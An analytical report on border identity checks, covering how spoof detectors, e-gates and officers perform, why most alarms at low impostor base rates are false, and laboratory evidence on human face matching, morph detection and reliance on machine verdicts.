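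Every detector missed more of the newer fakes, and for two of the three the difference was very large. Orrù and colleagues conclude that detectors still cope poorly with unknown attacks. The comparison can't show that novelty alone caused the difference, because the teams trained their detectors on different data and the newer fakes may be harder to detect. But an authority that bought the Dermalog detector because it missed 1 per cent of traditional fakes would not have known from that figure that it missed 40 per cent of the newer ones on the same scanner.

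The false alarms also depended on the scanner. With the same software, UNIFESP's detector flagged six times as many genuine fingers on one scanner as on the other. In a separate test of fingerprints photographed by phone, Dermalog's detector flagged at most 1.4 per cent of genuine fingers on two iPhones and a Samsung, but 93 per cent on a Huawei phone that was missing from its training data. If a border post replaced its sensors without retraining or recalibrating the detector, a sudden rise in spoof alarms could therefore be a technical fault.

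Results for a detector tested alone may not hold once it is part of a larger system. In another LivDet challenge, the entries had to combine spoof detection with fingerprint comparison. UNIFESP's combined system accepted only 0.2 per cent of the fakes, but it also rejected 99.7 per cent of genuine matches. Dermalog's entry missed 96 per cent of the fakes in this challenge, far more than in the one shown in the table.

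An attack can also look like a fault. The organisers digitally altered images of fake fingerprints to test how robust the detectors were. With one type of fake, the share of images from which Dermalog's software could extract no features rose from 7 to 88 per cent. The software made no decision about those images, so its rate of missed attacks fell. Orrù and colleagues consider this partly good, because a failure to extract features leads to immediate rejection. But the officer would see an unusable fingerprint and no spoof alarm.

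### Differences between travellers

Spoof detectors, like fingerprint scanners, may put older people at a disadvantage. The company ID R&D said, according to Biometric Update, that most active systems in the earlier DHS test had significantly more false alarms for older users. ID R&D had an interest in pointing this out because it was promoting its own passive detector, for which it reported no detectable bias. The claim is plausible, since active detectors require people to understand an instruction and follow it in time.

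Idemia said its detector caught every spoof attempt in each gender, race and skin-tone group in the same test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. This result concerns missed attacks, and a detector that catches every fake in all groups can still give one group more false alarms.

Such differences affect how much weight an officer should give an alarm. Suppose the detector flags 4 per cent of honest travellers over 75 and 1 per cent of everyone else, and that attempted spoofing is equally common in both groups and equally easy to detect. An alarm for an older traveller is then about a quarter as likely to be real as an alarm for anyone else. An officer who treats all alarms alike will suspect older people more often and with less reason.

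### From the laboratory to the border

None of these tests measured how often a detector raises false alarms among ordinary passengers at a working e-gate. The Barajas pilot used border equipment, but the presentations were staged. NIST used archived images, and DHS tested products for remote checks, where no officer is watching. False alarms could be more frequent at a border than in the laboratory, because travellers may be tired, in a hurry or standing in bright sunlight. They could also be less frequent, because a border authority can control the lighting and use dedicated sensors, while someone doing a remote check by phone may be anywhere.

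The laboratory figures for missed attacks are even harder to apply to a border. A laboratory chooses which artefacts to include and how many of each, so the average miss rate depends partly on those choices. At a border, an officer's presence may deter some impostors from using an artefact at all, and others may bring a type that no laboratory has tested.

Spoof alarms add to the cases that the face comparison cannot settle. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) wants new walk-through lanes for pre-approved travellers in which up to 5 per cent of passengers may fail to match, according to Biometric Update's *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*. Each lane must handle up to 3,500 passengers a day, so it could send 175 of them for further processing even without any spoof alarms.

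### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if hardly anyone attempts deception. The share of alarms that are false depends on three numbers: the base rate *b* of attempted deception, the detection rate *d* (1 minus APCER), and the false-alarm rate *f* (BPCER).

Share of alarms that are real = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The proportion of alarms that are real equals the share of all travellers who set off a real alarm divided by the share who set off any alarm, including honest travellers who set off a false one.

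CBP has published figures that allow a rough estimate of *b*. On 5 October 2026 it announced that it had checked more than 1 billion travellers with face recognition and had detected more than 2,300 impersonation attempts since 2018 (Infobae, *Más de 1.000 millones de viajeros ya fueron verificados con reconocimiento facial*, 2026). That is about 2.3 attempts per million travellers, or one in 435,000. In the same announcement, CBP said the system was more than 98 per cent accurate (Biometric Update, *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*, 2026). We cannot calculate *d* or *f* from this figure because it does not separate missed impostors from false alarms.

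Suppose a spoof detector catches 90 per cent of impostors and flags 1 per cent of honest travellers. Among 1 billion travellers, it would raise 2,070 real alarms and about 10 million false ones, so about one alarm in 4,800 would be real. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1 per cent, the false alarms would fall to about 1 million, and about one alarm in 480 would be real.

Catching more impostors changes this very little. If a detector caught every impostor but still flagged 1 per cent of honest travellers, about one in 4,350 of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about two honest travellers in a million. The LivDet round, with 1,750 genuine images per scanner, was far too small to confirm such a rate.

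At the same row of gates, which handles 10,000 travellers a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 100 false alarms a day, while an impostor turns up about once in six weeks. An alarm still raises the odds that a traveller is an impostor 90-fold, from one in 435,000 to about one in 4,800. That is a reason for a further check but very weak grounds for an accusation.

A US audit offers a comparison from real border checks, though it covers face mismatches, not spoof alarms. *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, examined the records of 51.1 million people who arrived at US airports between May 2019 and September 2021. Officers sent about 23,000 travellers aged 14 or over to a second-line check because their faces did not match their documents. CBP identified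 39 impostors, or one for every 590 referrals. Only about one traveller in 2,200 was referred, a far lower rate than in the spoof-alarm example, but almost none of those referred were identified as impostors.

The base rate also varies between places and periods. The airport figures give 0.8 impostors per million travellers. An earlier CBP count, which also covered land and sea crossings, gives almost 890 impostors among 91 million travellers, or nearly 10 per million, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Making Progress on Facial Comparison Deployments*. Much of the difference probably comes from the land border. Biometric Update's *2021 a good year facial recognition at US ports* reports that CBP had identified 46 alleged impostors at airports and 916 at pedestrian crossings by the end of 2021. The next table applies the same 90 per cent detection rate to all three counts.

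| Source of the base rate | Impostors caught per million travellers | Real alarms if 1% of honest travellers are flagged | Real alarms if 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airports, 2019–2021 | 0.8 | 1 in 14,600 | 1 in 1,460 |
| All CBP checks, October 2026 | 2.3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 480 |
| Earlier CBP count | 9.8 | 1 in 1,140 | 1 in 115 |

These counts include only the impostors whom CBP caught. DHS OIG states that its analysis leaves out anyone whose false document did not cause a mismatch and anyone whom the second-line check wrongly cleared. Some impostors probably got through, since officers did not always identify the testers who posed as impostors in CBP's covert tests. The audit's list of the 39 cases begins in late September 2020, more than a year into the period, and earlier impostors may have gone unnoticed. If the true number of impostors were ten times CBP's 2026 count,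 about one alarm in 480 would be real even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

The two numbers in CBP's announcement may also cover different periods. The impostor count starts in 2018, but CBP began using face recognition at airports in 2017, and the reports give no starting date for the 1 billion checks.

The example is also too optimistic about spoof detectors. It assumes that they could catch 90 per cent of all impostors, but most impostors may use no artefact. If only one in ten of the 2,300 had used one, about one spoof alarm in 48,000 would have been real. The audit gives an example of more ordinary deception, in which a man presented his brother's valid US passport. The face comparison caught him, but a spoof detector would have had nothing to detect because his face was live and undisguised.

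## How officers work out what went wrong

On the US figures, the odds of deception after a spoof alarm are about 1 to 4,800, but the officer still has to find the cause of the alarm. Suppose the kiosk that twice rejected the holidaymaker's fingerprints had also raised a spoof alarm. The officer could ask her to try again, send her to another kiosk, look at her fingertips, compare her face with her passport photograph, examine the passport, question her, or refer her to the second line. All of these take time, but only some are likely to give a different result for an impostor than for an honest woman with dry skin.

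### How much a check changes the odds

The likelihood ratio measures how well a check separates deception from innocent causes. It is the share of people attempting deception who get a particular result, divided by the share of honest people who get the same result. The odds before the check (the prior odds) and the odds after it (the posterior odds) are related as follows:

Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

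A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the check provides no evidence for or against deception. The table compares people who use an artefact with honest people who have set off a false alarm. The rates are illustrative, and each row starts again from odds of 1 to 4,800.

| Result of the check | Artefact users who get it | Honest travellers who get it | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
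| A retry fails | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1 to 3,200 |
| Another machine also fails | 90% | 30% | 3 | 1 to 1,600 |
| An inspection finds a suspected artefact | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 1 to 5 |
| An inspection finds nothing | 5% | 99.9% | 0.05 | 1 to 96,000 |

The inspection is by far the most useful check, but it still leaves the officer suspecting more honest travellers than impostors. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it wrongly flags about five of 4,800 honest travellers who set off the alarm, and there is only one impostor to find.

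Wrongly suspecting honest travellers affects the odds more than missing an occasional artefact. If officers found every artefact, the odds would stay close to 1 to 5. If they wrongly suspected 1 per cent of honest travellers, perhaps because they mistook plasters and scars for artefacts, the odds would be only 1 to 50. The odds would also be 1 to 50 if only one impostor in ten used an artefact, because the officer would then start from odds of 1 to 48,000.

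An officer can multiply the ratios of several checks only if the checks don't share a cause of failure. The retry and the second machine in the table have ratios of 1.5 and 3, but failing both does not make deception 4.5 times as likely, because a worn finger that fails the retry will probably fail on the second machine too.

### Trying again and trying another machine

A retry helps officers find momentary problems. Frontex observed that travellers had the most difficulty placing the passport on the reader, and that a badly placed passport almost always made the transaction fail. Some travellers did not know when to stop looking at the camera, and some looked down at the footprints painted on the floor to show them where to stand. An officer can solve all of these problems with a few words of advice, and if the traveller then passes, the officer has a plausible explanation for the first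 failure.

But a worn finger and a fake one may both fail again, and a pass is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. With the rates in the table, 40 per cent of honest travellers and 10 per cent of artefact users pass the retry, so a pass reduces the odds that the traveller is using an artefact only from 1:4,800 to 1:19,200. Further retries also give an impostor more chances. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, an impostor would have a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. An officer therefore has good reason to look at the traveller's fingers before allowing a third attempt.

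Having a traveller try a second kiosk is mainly a test of the equipment. If she passes there and the person behind her fails at the first kiosk, the first kiosk probably has a dirty or faulty scanner. If she fails at both while everyone else passes, the cause is more likely to be her skin, her stored record or deception.

Comparing gates by their number of exceptions can mislead officers. Frontex noticed that inexperienced travellers tend to use the gates nearest the queue, where they have watched other people, while experienced travellers go to the gates at the edges. The edge gates may therefore produce fewer exceptions even if all the gates have the same hardware, software and settings. If an officer sees many failures at the nearest gate, the cause may be inexperienced travellers rather than a technical fault.

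### Looking at the traveller and the passport

An officer who looks at the fingertips can see a covering, a plaster, cracked skin or a scar. The ratio of 950 applies only to artefacts. An inspection for altered fingerprints would probably have a much lower ratio, because Europol found that deliberate skin damage can be hard to tell from accidental damage.

Officers can also compare the woman's face with the passport photograph to check whether the passport is hers. They make mistakes at this too, but a clear match makes it less likely that she is an impostor. It does much less to rule out a concealer, who may be travelling on her own passport and hiding her fingerprints because the authorities hold them under another name.

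Examining a passport can expose a forgery, but not an impostor using someone else's genuine passport. *Border control and blurred responsibilities at the airport* (Møhl, 2019) reports that this kind of impostor was the most commonly reported document fraud at Copenhagen Airport when the anthropologist Perle Møhl did fieldwork there. A genuine passport is about as likely to pass examination when an impostor presents it as when its owner does (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so a pass gives officers almost no evidence of whether the traveller is the owner.

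Questions help if honest travellers can answer them and impostors cannot. Asking for a date of birth or home address is a poor test of a man carrying his brother's passport, as in the US audit, because he probably knows both. Asking about an earlier journey that only the passport's owner made might work better. Similarly, anyone can say that years of manual work have worn down their fingerprints, so the officer should give this explanation more weight if the traveller's hands show signs of such work.

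The second-line check gives the officer more time and usually brings in a colleague with more expertise. In Copenhagen, civil officers with nine weeks of training did the same work in the booths as police officers, but had to call in the police about database hits or suspected fraud. If an inspection has raised the odds to 1 to 5, the second line would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 45 to reach odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. A longer conversation about the same suspicious fingertip is unlikely to provide that, but new prints that an officer takes from the bare finger and compares with an earlier record might.

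### Frontex's rules for exceptions

Frontex requires every border authority to have a handbook with detailed instructions for exceptions, and requires officers to practise the measures. Frontex's own list of responses is a starting point for this handbook. It also recommends training some officers at each site as expert users who can diagnose faults without waiting for the supplier.

| Exception | Response that Frontex recommends |
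|---|---|
| Power cut, network failure or failed component | Open one or two gates and check travellers by hand at the supervision station. If this is impossible, close the gates and use the ordinary desks. |
| One gate out of service | Close it physically so that nobody tries to use it. |
| Badly placed passport | Show the traveller how to place it, on the screen, by voice or in person. |
| Traveller who moves too much or looks away | Give advice, then send the traveller to a manual check if it does not help. |
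| Two people in one gate | Stop them and find out why they went in together. |
| Failed biometric verification | Let the operator decide, with a manual identity check and a second-line check as necessary. |
| Broken or unreadable chip | Send the traveller to the second line for a closer examination of the document. |
| Database hit that requires action, or missing security feature | Send the traveller to the second line. |

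For most of these exceptions, the officer does not need to know the cause before acting. A power cut affects every traveller, and a badly placed passport needs turning over regardless of who owns it. The officer most needs a diagnosis when biometric verification fails, but Frontex gives the least guidance on this exception. It does not say how low a score has to be before the traveller needs a closer check, or which signs should count in the traveller's favour.

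### Whether a faulty chip is a red flag

Frontex gives firmer advice about passport chips, telling border authorities to treat anomalies as "a red flag indicating a possible risk situation". This advice follows a list of innocent reasons why gates reject genuine passports, such as an expired certificate or a missing public key (the number a gate needs to test a signature). Frontex also defines a "defect" as a production error that affects a large number of documents, and notes that withdrawing them is impractical or even impossible if they are foreign. In a footnote to the red-flag advice, it notes that under EU law a failed match does not by itself make a passport invalid for crossing the border.

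The advice is hard to judge because Frontex does not say how common these failures are among honest travellers. Suppose, for illustration, that one honest traveller in 1,000 has an unreadable chip, as does one impostor in ten. Unreadable chips would then be 100 times as common among impostors, which would justify calling them a warning sign. But if the odds of deception start at 1 to 435,000, as in the US count, an unreadable chip raises them only to 1 to 4,350. Even if every impostor had an unreadable chip, the odds would be 1 to 435.

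A row of gates that handles 10,000 travellers a day would then send ten of them to the second line because their chips could not be read. If one impostor in ten had an unreadable chip, those referrals would include an impostor about once every 14 months. An officer who treated every unreadable chip as a "red flag" would learn within weeks that it almost never indicated fraud, and might then examine the rare impostor as casually as everyone else.

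The second-line check can still be worthwhile, because an unreadable chip rules out the electronic test that Frontex considers the primary one. An officer then has to examine the printed page more closely, however honest the traveller seems. The unreadable chip is not a reason to be more suspicious of the traveller.

If a known production defect puts the same error in every passport in a series, the error is equally common among honest holders and impostors who use those passports, so its likelihood ratio is 1. States can publish these errors in signed defect lists, some of which also contain corrections. An officer can identify the cause from such a list, but not by talking to the traveller. No such list exists for chips that have stopped working, and the likelihood ratio for a dead chip is unknown because, as Magnasco complains, few organisations record the condition of the chip in fraud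 cases.

### Officers and e-gates at Copenhagen Airport

Møhl spent five months with the border police in Copenhagen in 2016 and 2017. She sat beside officers at the e-gates and the manual desks, followed their checks on flights and took notes, but held no formal interviews. About 19,500 people crossed the external border at the airport each day. *IDentities and Identity* introduces a journal issue on such fieldwork and argues that biometric technologies depend on "substantial human interpretation". The e-gates in Copenhagen are a good example of this.

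A civil officer whom Møhl calls Sandra supervised six gates from a glass booth. She could see the travellers through the window, and one of her two screens showed their pictures and face-match scores. A police officer near the gates told people to stand still, look at the camera or take off their glasses. The officers called this kind of work "helping" the system.

Sandra also opened gates that had refused a traveller. Sometimes she could see that the gate had counted a person with a lot of hand luggage as two people. At other times the software did not recognise a traveller whose face she could easily match with the pictures on her screen. She said she was learning to see in two dimensions, like the machine.

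These decisions rest on different evidence. Anyone looking through the window can see the luggage that set off the alarm. When Sandra overrules a failed face match, she replaces the software's judgement with her own and may not know why the match failed. An impostor who closely resembles the passport's real owner could also convince her. Møhl's account shows how officers reasoned, but she did not count how often they overruled the gates or how often they were right.

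Most database hits were also false. A traveller might trigger one by sharing a surname or part of a document number with a wanted person. Sandra would read the entry, judge how well it fitted the traveller and call a police officer if she was in doubt. This check can be good at separating true hits from false ones because the entry may contain details the search did not use. Thousands of people may share a wanted person's surname, but few will also share their first name and date of birth.

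The officers also looked for suspicious behaviour. Sandra once noticed a man stop in front of the e-gates and then move to the manual desk. She alerted her colleagues there, and he turned out to be trying to fly to the UK on someone else's EU passport. His change of lane was useful evidence, but one case does not show how useful such changes are in general. Paul and Kühne found that many honest travellers hesitate at e-gates. Others change lanes because their passports are not eligible.

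Sandra had also identified the man as East African. Several officers told Møhl that checks on flights within the Schengen area, where passports are not routinely checked, led them to select people by ethnic appearance. If officers follow up hesitation more often in some groups than in others, they will catch more impostors in those groups even if deception is no more common there. Their experience will then seem to confirm that they were looking at the right people.

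#### A threshold lowered for faster queues

The officers' work also depended on a match threshold they did not control. The airport company wanted passengers to pass quickly through the border and into the shopping areas. It monitored the queues with ceiling sensors and used the results in negotiations with the police and the suppliers of the gates. In Møhl's account, Frontex recommended a score of "say 50", the airport company wanted 42, and the maintenance company chose something in between.

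Møhl seems to offer these scores as examples, since Frontex's guidelines limit error rates and the score that meets those limits depends on the software. But the officers could see on their screens that people were passing with lower scores than before. They knew a technician had changed the setting, although those involved found it hard to say who had decided this. One officer said the bosses could turn down the machine's vigilance with the click of a mouse, but "can't turn down mine".

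A lower threshold also makes each refusal a stronger reason for suspicion. In the earlier example, a match threshold of 60 refuses 50 of 1,000 genuine travellers and 999 of 1,000 impostors, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 20. A threshold of 50 refuses only 10 genuine travellers and 990 impostors, which raises the ratio to 99. Officers used to harmless refusals might therefore overrule the gate too readily after the change, when the gate is also letting more impostors through.

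Technical faults could affect several gates at once. On sunny summer days, light shone into the cameras and spoiled the pictures. Officers sometimes switched the system off when it began to malfunction, and Møhl records that problems at one gate could spread to others "like a virus". Trouble at several gates at once is strong evidence of a technical fault because unrelated travellers are unlikely to start trying to deceive the system at the same moment.

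### When the travel record is wrong

An EES file can create suspicion even if the traveller has passed every biometric check. In *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, Pasola reports that when the novelist was leaving France in October 2026, an officer at Marseille airport told her she had overstayed. She had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in six months, and the limit is 90 in any 180. The system had not correctly recorded her exit from Portugal in May. A senior officer warned her she could face a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she came back before the record was corrected.

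The officer could have spotted the fault from the record itself. Moyes had just spent five days in France, so she must have entered again in October. If the system held that entry, it showed two entries with no exit between them. Someone who had stayed since May could have a second entry only if she had left unnoticed and returned. The second entry shows that an exit is missing from the file, but it does not prove when she left Portugal, so she would still need other evidence for her 23 days.

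Passport stamps would be one form of such evidence. Michelle O'Gorman had them when officers stopped her at Faro airport on 28 March 2026, according to The Spanish Eye's *Brit wrongly banned from the EU due to Entry Exit System glitch* (2026). She said she had spent 61 days in the area and that the officers refused to listen. This is only her account, but if it is accurate, the officers ignored a check that could have distinguished a missing record from a real overstay. They would have had to examine the stamps for forgery, but honest travellers are far more likely than overstayers to have a complete and consistent set.

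At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, an officer found a technical explanation for why the e-gates had rejected a traveller. The traveller told Pasola that he had several EES files and the gates could not determine which one to use. Having more than one file can also be a sign of multiple identities. An officer can tell the difference by comparing the files. Duplicates with the same name and passport number suggest an administrative error, whereas the same fingerprints under unrelated names need further explanation.

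#### The twin at Cluj-Napoca

At the end of May 2026, border officers told a British woman flying home from Cluj-Napoca in Romania that the EES held no exit after a visit to Amsterdam in April. The visitor had been her identical twin. When she explained this, the officers suspected her of lending her sister her passport, which she denied. They questioned her for about 15 minutes and eventually let her fly. Digi24's *Sistemul de control la frontieră al UE a confundat două surori gemene* relays her account from Politico, her employer.

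The sisters had the same surname, date of birth and nationality, and their faces were too similar for the system to tell apart. Romania Insider's *EU’s Entry-Exit border control system mistakenly identifies two identical twin sisters* reports that their first names, fingerprints and passports were different. The officers could have used those differences to test three explanations against the Amsterdam record, if the record was complete.

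| Explanation | Passport number in the Amsterdam record | Fingerprints in the Amsterdam record |
|---|---|---|
| The woman went to Amsterdam herself | Hers | Hers |
| She lent her passport to her sister | Hers | Her sister's |
| Her sister used her own passport and someone or something confused the files | Her sister's | Her sister's |

Fingerprints alone could have shown that she had not made the journey, but clearing her of lending the passport would have required the passport number. Checking her face again would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because her face would be the same under all three explanations.

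A twin makes it easier to lend a passport, but also makes an innocent confusion of two files much more likely. The officers seem to have drawn only the suspicious conclusion. Niovi Vavoula, who holds a chair in cyber policy at the University of Luxembourg, told Politico that they appeared to have relied on facial images alone. She called this anchoring bias, which means giving too much weight to the first clue and ignoring the rest of the evidence.

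The cause of the confusion remains in dispute. Vavoula suspected two errors, a wrongly recorded exit in Amsterdam and a poor check in Cluj. According to Digi24, the Romanian Border Police concluded from an internal review that the EES had worked correctly and that their staff had not followed procedure. They gave the staff more training and described the case as an isolated incident. Both explanations involve a mistake in the Cluj check. A missing exit from Amsterdam would explain why the sister seemed to have overstayed, but not why officers attached her journey to another woman with another passport.

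A similar confusion has affected a British system. VisasNews' *Woman stranded in Spain after UK eVisa mixes her up with twin* reports that Nidia Webb, who had lived in the UK for eight years, could not return from Spain because her electronic immigration status was linked to her identical twin. She said the Home Office had told her that this was a known technical issue. Twins must be much more common among people whose files a face-recognition system has confused than among travellers in general, so an officer should take it seriously when a traveller says they have been mistaken for their twin.

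### When the gate almost accepts an impostor

In Cluj, the officers suspected an honest traveller because her face matched too well. A close match can also help an impostor. Sandra told Møhl about a man who tried to board a flight from Copenhagen to Heathrow with another person's passport. An airline security agent noticed and called the police, whose document unit then put him through the e-gate three times. He almost passed once.

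Checking the man's passport would not have exposed him if it was genuine, and a retry would have given him another chance to pass. A person exposed him through a visual comparison, without a match score to rely on. Sandra concluded that sometimes the machine works better and sometimes the human eye does. One second-hand story cannot show which is better on average, but it shows why an officer should not assume that a pass on the third attempt explains the first two failures.

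If "almost" meant that the man scored a few points too low, a small reduction in the threshold, like the one the airport company wanted, would have opened the gate. Sandra's screen would then have shown an ordinary crossing with a rather low score, and she would have had to notice it among all the others.

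## How well officers detect deception, alone and with a machine's verdict

Psychologists have tested both people and machines in experiments on unfamiliar face matching. Participants compare two pictures of strangers, or a stranger with a picture, and decide whether both show the same person. Pairs that show the same person are called matching, and the rest mismatching. An officer faces a mismatching pair when an impostor presents someone else's passport.

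### Comparing a stranger with a photograph

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney passport office. They issue passports rather than guard a border, but they routinely check people against photographs. Carrying numbered cards, 34 students went up in turn to the officers' desks. The officer typed the number into a laptop, which showed for ten seconds a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one. The officers wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the valid photographs and wrongly accepted 14 per cent of those showing someone else.

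They therefore rejected 86 per cent of the impostors and 6 per cent of the honest students, so impostors were about 14 times as likely to be rejected (a likelihood ratio of about 14). A rejection is useful evidence of deception, but far too weak to make deception likely when impostors are as rare as in the US counts.

The test was also easier than a border check. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each lookalike from a small group of students. A passport photograph may be ten years old, and an impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles him.

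Two years later, White and colleagues tested the effect of older photographs. They asked 27 officers and 38 students to compare new pictures of the same people with either the two-year-old ones or the photographs on their official identity documents. Together, the officers and students recognised only 71 per cent of the matching pairs but correctly rejected 89 per cent of the mismatching ones. As people age, they look less like their old photographs but no more like anyone else's, so an old passport photograph mainly makes officers more likely to suspect honest travellers.

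The officers took much longer than the students but were more accurate in only one of the four conditions. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79 per cent on average, against 81 per cent for the general population. Long-serving officers did no better than recent recruits. Nearly all had taken a short course on comparing faces feature by feature, which seems to have helped little. Scores varied widely between officers. Some made no errors on a test, while others scored below 70 per cent when guessing would have given 50.

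Other studies of professionals are more mixed. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Wirth and Carbon in which German passport officers outperformed novices, although those who had served longest tended to do worse. Initial training may have helped these officers, with the benefit fading later. Professional facial examiners, who compare faces in detail, reliably outperform ordinary participants, as do "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. Some people may therefore be able to do the task well, but length of service is a poor guide to who they are.

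### When impostors are rare

Half of the pairs in a typical face-matching experiment are mismatches, but almost none are at a border, and this may change how people judge the pairs. According to Mueller and colleagues, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that participants missed about 25 per cent of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. In *You shall not pass* (2020), participants made more errors on whichever type of pair was rarer, including matching pairs when only 20 per cent of the pairs matched, which suggests that the effect has little to do with mismatches as such.

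Signal detection theory offers an explanation. In this model, each pair gives the observer an impression of similarity, and the observer answers "same" if the impression is strong enough. The strength that the observer requires is called the criterion, and it works much like a gate's match threshold. A separate quantity, sensitivity (d′), measures how well the observer's impressions distinguish the two types of pair:

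d′ = z(share of matching pairs accepted) − z(share of mismatching pairs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The Sydney officers accepted 94 per cent of valid photographs and 14 per cent of wrong ones, so their d′ as a group was about 1.56 + 1.08 = 2.64.

If an officer with this sensitivity relaxes the criterion until half of all impostors get through, the second term becomes zero and the officer accepts 99.6 per cent of honest travellers. Wrongful refusals fall from 600 to about 40 per 10,000 honest travellers, although the officer's eyesight and skill haven't changed. Queues are shorter and hardly anyone complains, but only the impostors who get through know that they were wrongly accepted.

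Not every study finds that rare mismatches are harder to detect. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 78 people three blocks of 40 pairs of faces, each pair with an algorithm's verdict. Mismatches made up 50, 10 or 5 per cent of the pairs in a block. Their rarity had no significant effect on accuracy, although participants were more inclined to answer "same" when mismatches were rare. But the two blocks with rare mismatches contained only four and two of them, and each block used different faces, so a few unusually easy or difficult faces could have hidden an effect.

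Kokje and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found no significant effect on accuracy. They point out that Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether their answers were correct, while participants in the experiments that found no effect received no feedback. Feedback may have taught participants that "same" was usually the right answer. If so, the effect could be weaker at borders, where officers rarely receive feedback.

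Weatherford and colleagues (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals were no better than other people at matching faces to identity documents. They attribute the errors to the professionals' limited awareness of how often they are wrong and possible reliance on digital aids, especially when fakes are rare.

Laboratories cannot easily reproduce how rare impostors are at a border. At the US rate of one detected impostor in 435,000 travellers, a participant who spent five seconds on each pair would work for about 600 hours before seeing a mismatch. *You shall not pass* argues that laboratory results probably underestimate the errors in real identity checks for this reason. That extrapolation is reasonable, but an officer's miss rate at the border cannot be determined from experiments in which the lowest mismatch rates were 5 or 10 per cent.

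### Morphed photographs and masks

A morphed photograph is harder to judge than a lookalike's passport because it contains part of the traveller's own face, so an officer who looks only for a resemblance will find one.

In an experiment by Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 28 people who did not know about morphs accepted 68 per cent of evenly blended ones as matches, according to a review by Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022). Robertson's team then told another 42 people about morphs and let them answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (2017) reports that one of these participants spotted only 14 per cent of the evenly blended pictures and another spotted all of them. People who were good at ordinary face matching were not significantly better at finding morphs.

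Godage and colleagues ran a much larger test with 469 professionals who check identities or documents, and 103 students. Participants saw a trusted picture, such as one from an e-gate camera, beside a second picture, and decided whether the second was genuine or a morph. The researchers had manually removed visible traces of blending from the morphs. A subset of 410 professionals also judged pictures without a trusted one for comparison. Accuracy here is the average of the share of morphs detected and the share of genuine pictures accepted, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

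| Group | Participants with a trusted picture | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Second-line document examiners | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Students | 103 | 56.9% | not tested |

The border guards did only moderately better than the students, and without a trusted picture they did not do much better than guessing. Their figures are uncertain because the paper gives exactly the same two percentages for a mixed group called "other", possibly through a copying error.

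Professionals given a trusted picture were 64 per cent accurate overall, with individual scores ranging from 20 to 99.5 per cent. On unretouched digital pictures, participants missed 39 per cent of the morphs and wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the genuine photographs. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 (61 ÷ 37), so an officer's feeling that a picture is a morph would barely change the odds. Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues also found wide differences between people when they tested 306 participants on swapped, morphed and retouched faces (*Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, 2022).

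Training in face comparison made no statistically significant difference. Participants without any scored 63 per cent, those with six to 12 months scored 68 per cent, and those with more than five years scored 63 per cent. Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive training programme for detecting morphs, so most of this training probably dealt with other things.

Practice during the test seemed to help more. Average accuracy rose from 58 per cent in the first 100 pairs to 69 per cent in the last 100. But the paper lists only 16 of the 400 pairs as two genuine photographs, and participants could see their running scores. Some may have learned to answer "morph" more often, which would cause many false alarms at a border, where almost every photograph is genuine.

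Detecting a realistic silicone mask takes a different skill from matching faces. An officer may correctly judge that the mask resembles the passport photograph yet not notice that it is a mask. The flight attendant in the Hong Kong case did not need a passport photograph to become suspicious. An officer's score on a face-matching test is therefore a poor guide to whether they would notice a mask.

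### How a machine's verdict changes the answer

Operators at e-gates usually compare two faces with the machine's result already on the screen. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) tested how such a result affects people's judgement. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 15 were mismatches. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were correct, 20 per cent wrong and 20 per cent unresolved.

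The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels and the second group to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The third group received feedback on every answer in the first of three rounds and saw no wrong labels until the last round, so they had good reason to trust the labels by then.

| Experiment | Matching pairs: accuracy with correct label | Matching pairs: accuracy with wrong label | Mismatching pairs: accuracy with correct label | Mismatching pairs: accuracy with wrong label |
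|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 81% | 72% | 69% | 61% |
| Check the labels | 85% | 66% | 70% | 48% |
| Trust built up first | – | 25 points lower | – | 39 points lower |

The labels influenced people even when they tried to ignore them. In the second experiment, participants accepted pairs of different people 52 per cent of the time when the pairs were wrongly labelled "same", compared with 31 per cent when they were labelled "unresolved". This suggests that an operator at a gate is more likely to miss an impostor if the machine has already accepted him.

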